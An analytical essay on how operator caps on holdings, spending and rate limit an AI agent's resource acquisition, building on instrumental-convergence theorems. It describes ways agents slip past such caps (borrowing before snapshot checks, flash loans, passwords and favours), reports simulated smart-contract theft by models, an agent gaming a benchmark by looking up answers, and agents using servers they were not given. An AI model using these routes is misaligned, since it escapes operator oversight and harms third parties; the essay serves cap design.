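*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the best-known mathematical argument that agents will take resources, but it leaves out how long it takes to acquire them. It describes a universe made of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Actions can require or produce resources, which here include technology and anything else that makes further actions possible.

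The agent values each region by its final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if every final state there has the same value. The question is whether it will leave such a region alone.

The answer depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". This is a series of actions in a region that produces new resources and gives back whatever it used. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with is a free lunch. They prove three theorems about an agent that is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to a region:

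- If a cheap lunch there uses only resources that some best plan leaves idle, at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If the resources from the cheap lunch also make possible a better result than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

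Under the first theorem alone, taking the resources and leaving them may be equally good for the agent, in which case even a tiny penalty for taking them would make leaving them the better choice. Under the second theorem, the agent gains by taking them, so the penalty has to be larger than that gain.

A small example in the paper illustrates both cases. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, then use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it doesn't care about one region of 100 bits. If there are at least 100 zeros elsewhere, every optimal plan destroys at least 99 of those bits. If there are only three zeros elsewhere, the agent needs three units of energy. It has no reason to destroy the other 97 bits, but doing so carries no penalty in the model.

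The model makes generous assumptions about resources and time. A cheap lunch uses up no resources in the long run and takes nothing away from the agent's other work. Only the final state counts and the number of steps is unlimited, so a plan that reaches it in a million steps is as good as one that takes ten. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually return the energy spent on making them. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so it excludes investments that take time to do so.

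If the model included a deadline by treating the remaining steps as a resource, every action would use one up, and there would be no cheap lunches. We could not then use the theorems to determine whether the agent takes resources, and would have to use the payback inequality instead. The theorems are therefore a good guide to an agent with unlimited time, but a poor one to an agent with only a few hours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited reasoning ability to future work, and suggest that such agents may have extra reasons to acquire computing power.

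### Holdings, spending and rate

Operators can cap resources in three ways. A cap on holdings limits how much the agent has at any moment. A cap on total spending limits the sum of its payments over the run, and a rate limit restricts how much it may gain or spend in an hour.

Suppose the figure is $1,000 in each case. Under the cap on holdings, an agent that earns and spends $1,000 every hour can spend $24,000 a day. Under the cap on spending, it has to stop spending after $1,000, but it can still accumulate any amount of resources that cost it nothing. Drexler expects AI systems to typically acquire resources by selling useful services, or through theft or fraud, and all of these can bring in far more than the agent spends. Under the rate limit of $1,000 an hour, the agent can spend $168,000 in a week.

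A cap on holdings reduces an agent's reason to acquire more because it limits m. If an agent has ten servers and may hold eleven, m is at most 1.1, and an acquisition during a one-hour run is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five and a half minutes. Renting a server in two minutes would still be worthwhile. The cap removes the reason to acquire more only if it equals what the agent already has, and even then the agent may have a reason to get the cap raised.

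None of this determines how quickly the agent reaches the cap. If an agent starts with 1 per cent of its cap and doubles its holdings every ten minutes, it reaches the cap after

10 × log₂(100) ≈ 66 minutes

Changing the cap has little effect on when the agent reaches it. If the operator halves the cap, the agent reaches it ten minutes sooner, and if the operator makes it ten times higher, the agent takes another 33 minutes. An operator who checks after half an hour sees only 8 per cent of the cap in use and might think there is plenty of time.

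Of the three kinds of cap, only a rate limit changes this. If the agent may add no more than 5 per cent of the cap each hour, it takes about 20 hours to reach the cap. The limit must be set in clock time, because a limit per token would let an agent on faster hardware acquire resources faster.

Doubling every ten minutes is very fast for anything an agent has to pay for. An agent that reinvests everything it earns can grow that quickly only if each new server earns back its price in about 14 minutes, which ordinary rented servers don't. Prices may also rise as the agent buys more. In the real version of Cookie Clicker, each purchase of an item raises its price by 15 per cent, so the fifty-first costs over a thousand times as much as the first. These limits don't apply to resources that an agent can take or copy for free. The Slammer worm, for example, took only ten minutes to reach most of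 the machines it could infect.

An advertising agent can stay within both a total cap and a rate limit and still spend too much. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov imagines an agent with a $200,000 budget that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertisements. The first useful sales figures take 48 hours, and by then the agent has committed $48,000 to a change that nobody has assessed.

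Popov proposes a separate allowance for untested changes, such as $12,000. At $1,000 an hour, the agent would use this up in 12 hours and then have to wait another 36 for the figures. He adds that the agent must not be able to reset the allowance by moving to another advertising channel or handing the money to a second agent, and must not be rewarded for using it up. Popov is a media executive writing an opinion piece, and he reports no trial of the idea. Still, the allowance ties the amount at risk to how long people need to tell whether the agent is doing well, which neither the total cap nor the rate limit does on its own.

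### Borrowing before the check

The timing of the check also matters. If the operator only compares the agent's holdings at the start and end of the afternoon, the agent can borrow a hundred servers at two o'clock, use them for an hour and return them before the check at six. It passes despite having used a hundred server-hours that the cap was supposed to prevent. Returning the servers also takes time, so the agent gains from borrowing only if acquiring and returning them together take less than W(1 − 1/m).

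Flash loans reduce the borrowing time to almost nothing. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan, which is made in cryptocurrency, within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect. The lender therefore needs no security, and someone with very little money can briefly control an enormous sum. This is about as close as finance comes to the free lunch that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe.

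Both honest traders and thieves use these loans. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes attacks in which the attacker uses a large flash loan to briefly distort a price, profits from the distortion, and repays the loan. Comparing the attacker's account before and after would show the profit but not the much larger loan that made it possible.

A check every minute would miss the loan too, because the borrower never holds the money between transactions. An hourly rate limit would miss it if the software subtracts repayments from loans, because the total would be near zero. To catch it, the operator's software has to examine each transaction before it goes through and count the full amount borrowed.

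### What agents could gain for a few dollars

A spending cap protects outsiders only if large gains require large spending. Researchers have tested this on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. A flaw in one can let a stranger take the money, so the value of a successful attack is easy to measure. All the attacks described here took place in simulation.

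Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a study for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each run lasted at most 60 minutes. Together the models succeeded on 207 contracts, worth $550.1 million. The total was $4.6 million when counting only thefts that took place after the models' training data ended.

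These totals are weak evidence about profit, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 examine 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The model found two new flaws and took $3,694, a profit of $218.

That is a return of about 6 per cent, from runs that could all have happened in parallel. If an agent could repeat this with the same return, it would double its money after about eleven and a half rounds. But it would run out of targets, since the 2,849 contracts came from six months of new contracts. A real attacker would also have had to act before other people did. Someone else exploited one of the two flaws four days after the model found it.

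The amount an agent could take depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Xiao and colleagues found no clear link between how complex an attack was and how much it earned, and two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the value in the $4.6 million test. A cap on the agent's costs therefore doesn't limit its gains. The agent's skill also mattered. GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by exploiting the same flaw.

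In the main tests, however, each agent started with a million units of simulated cryptocurrency, a large sum. The $1.22 covers only the cost of running the model. A real agent with a few dollars would have had to borrow the rest of the money it needed, and might not have been able to carry out some of the attacks.

Later results point to larger gains. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models up to eight attempts at each of 12 recent thefts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount Anthropic's best models take in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, one large balance can change that trend considerably.

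Higher spending did not reliably produce better results in *CyberChainBench* (2026). DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent on attacks at $0.37 a case and made a simulated profit of $44.7 million. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 per cent at $4.45 a case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 20.2 per cent at $14.92. A cap of $1 a case would have stopped the two more expensive models but not DeepSeek V4.

Other tests suggest some of these figures are too high. On a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, the best model exploited 72 per cent of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. But *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and software on 22 real incidents the models could not have seen in training. The best combination found 65 per cent of the flaws, and none of the 26 produced a working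 attack.

The company a16z crypto first found that an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of 20 incidents, then discovered that it had looked up what the real attackers did. After the researchers blocked such lookups, it succeeded on two, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. Its success rate rose to 70 per cent when they gave it guidance, but they had based the guidance on the same 20 incidents.

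These tests differ in the models, the number of attempts and the help each agent received, so no single success rate applies to all of them. Even the lower rates matter when an attempt costs about a dollar. If one run in a thousand succeeds and earns $2,000, a thousand runs at $1.22 each make a profit of $780, and a cap of $5 per run would allow all of them.

### Passwords, favours and data centres

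In most of these cases the operator could at least measure the gain in dollars, but many useful things have no price or quantity that a cap could limit. A password for a company's payroll system, for example, costs nothing to hold and takes up a few bytes. An agent with ten servers that obtains this password still has ten servers, but it can do much more.

An agent with access to machines doesn't need to own them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers without buying or renting any of them. If an operator had capped the number of machines in the agents' own accounts, the count under that cap would not have changed. Under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's broad definition, the passwords and access the agents used would count as resources because they make new actions possible. An operator can't easily cap resources in that sense, since almost any fact might make some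 new action possible.

Influence is even harder to count. If the conference agent does a favour for a hotel manager, the manager may later lend it an account or approve a payment without checking. A spending cap would count any money the agent spent on the favour, but not what the agent gained from it. Operators can protect against some of this by giving the agent passwords that expire when the run ends and requiring a second person to approve large payments.

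Caps work much better against plans that need a lot of resources. An agent limited to $5,000 can't buy a factory, hire a thousand people for a month or build a data centre. It may steal or borrow a little extra without anyone noticing, but those plans need thousands of times more, which is hard to get unnoticed. The cap has to cover all runs together, since otherwise ten thousand runs could pool $5,000 each.

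Training a leading model also takes many chips. An agent with a hundred AI chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, would need almost 160 years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. A cap of a hundred chips therefore rules out training a successor of that size on the agent's own machines, even if the agent reaches the cap in its first hour. The agent would have to persuade a company with a large data centre to do the training, in which case it would need no chips of its own.
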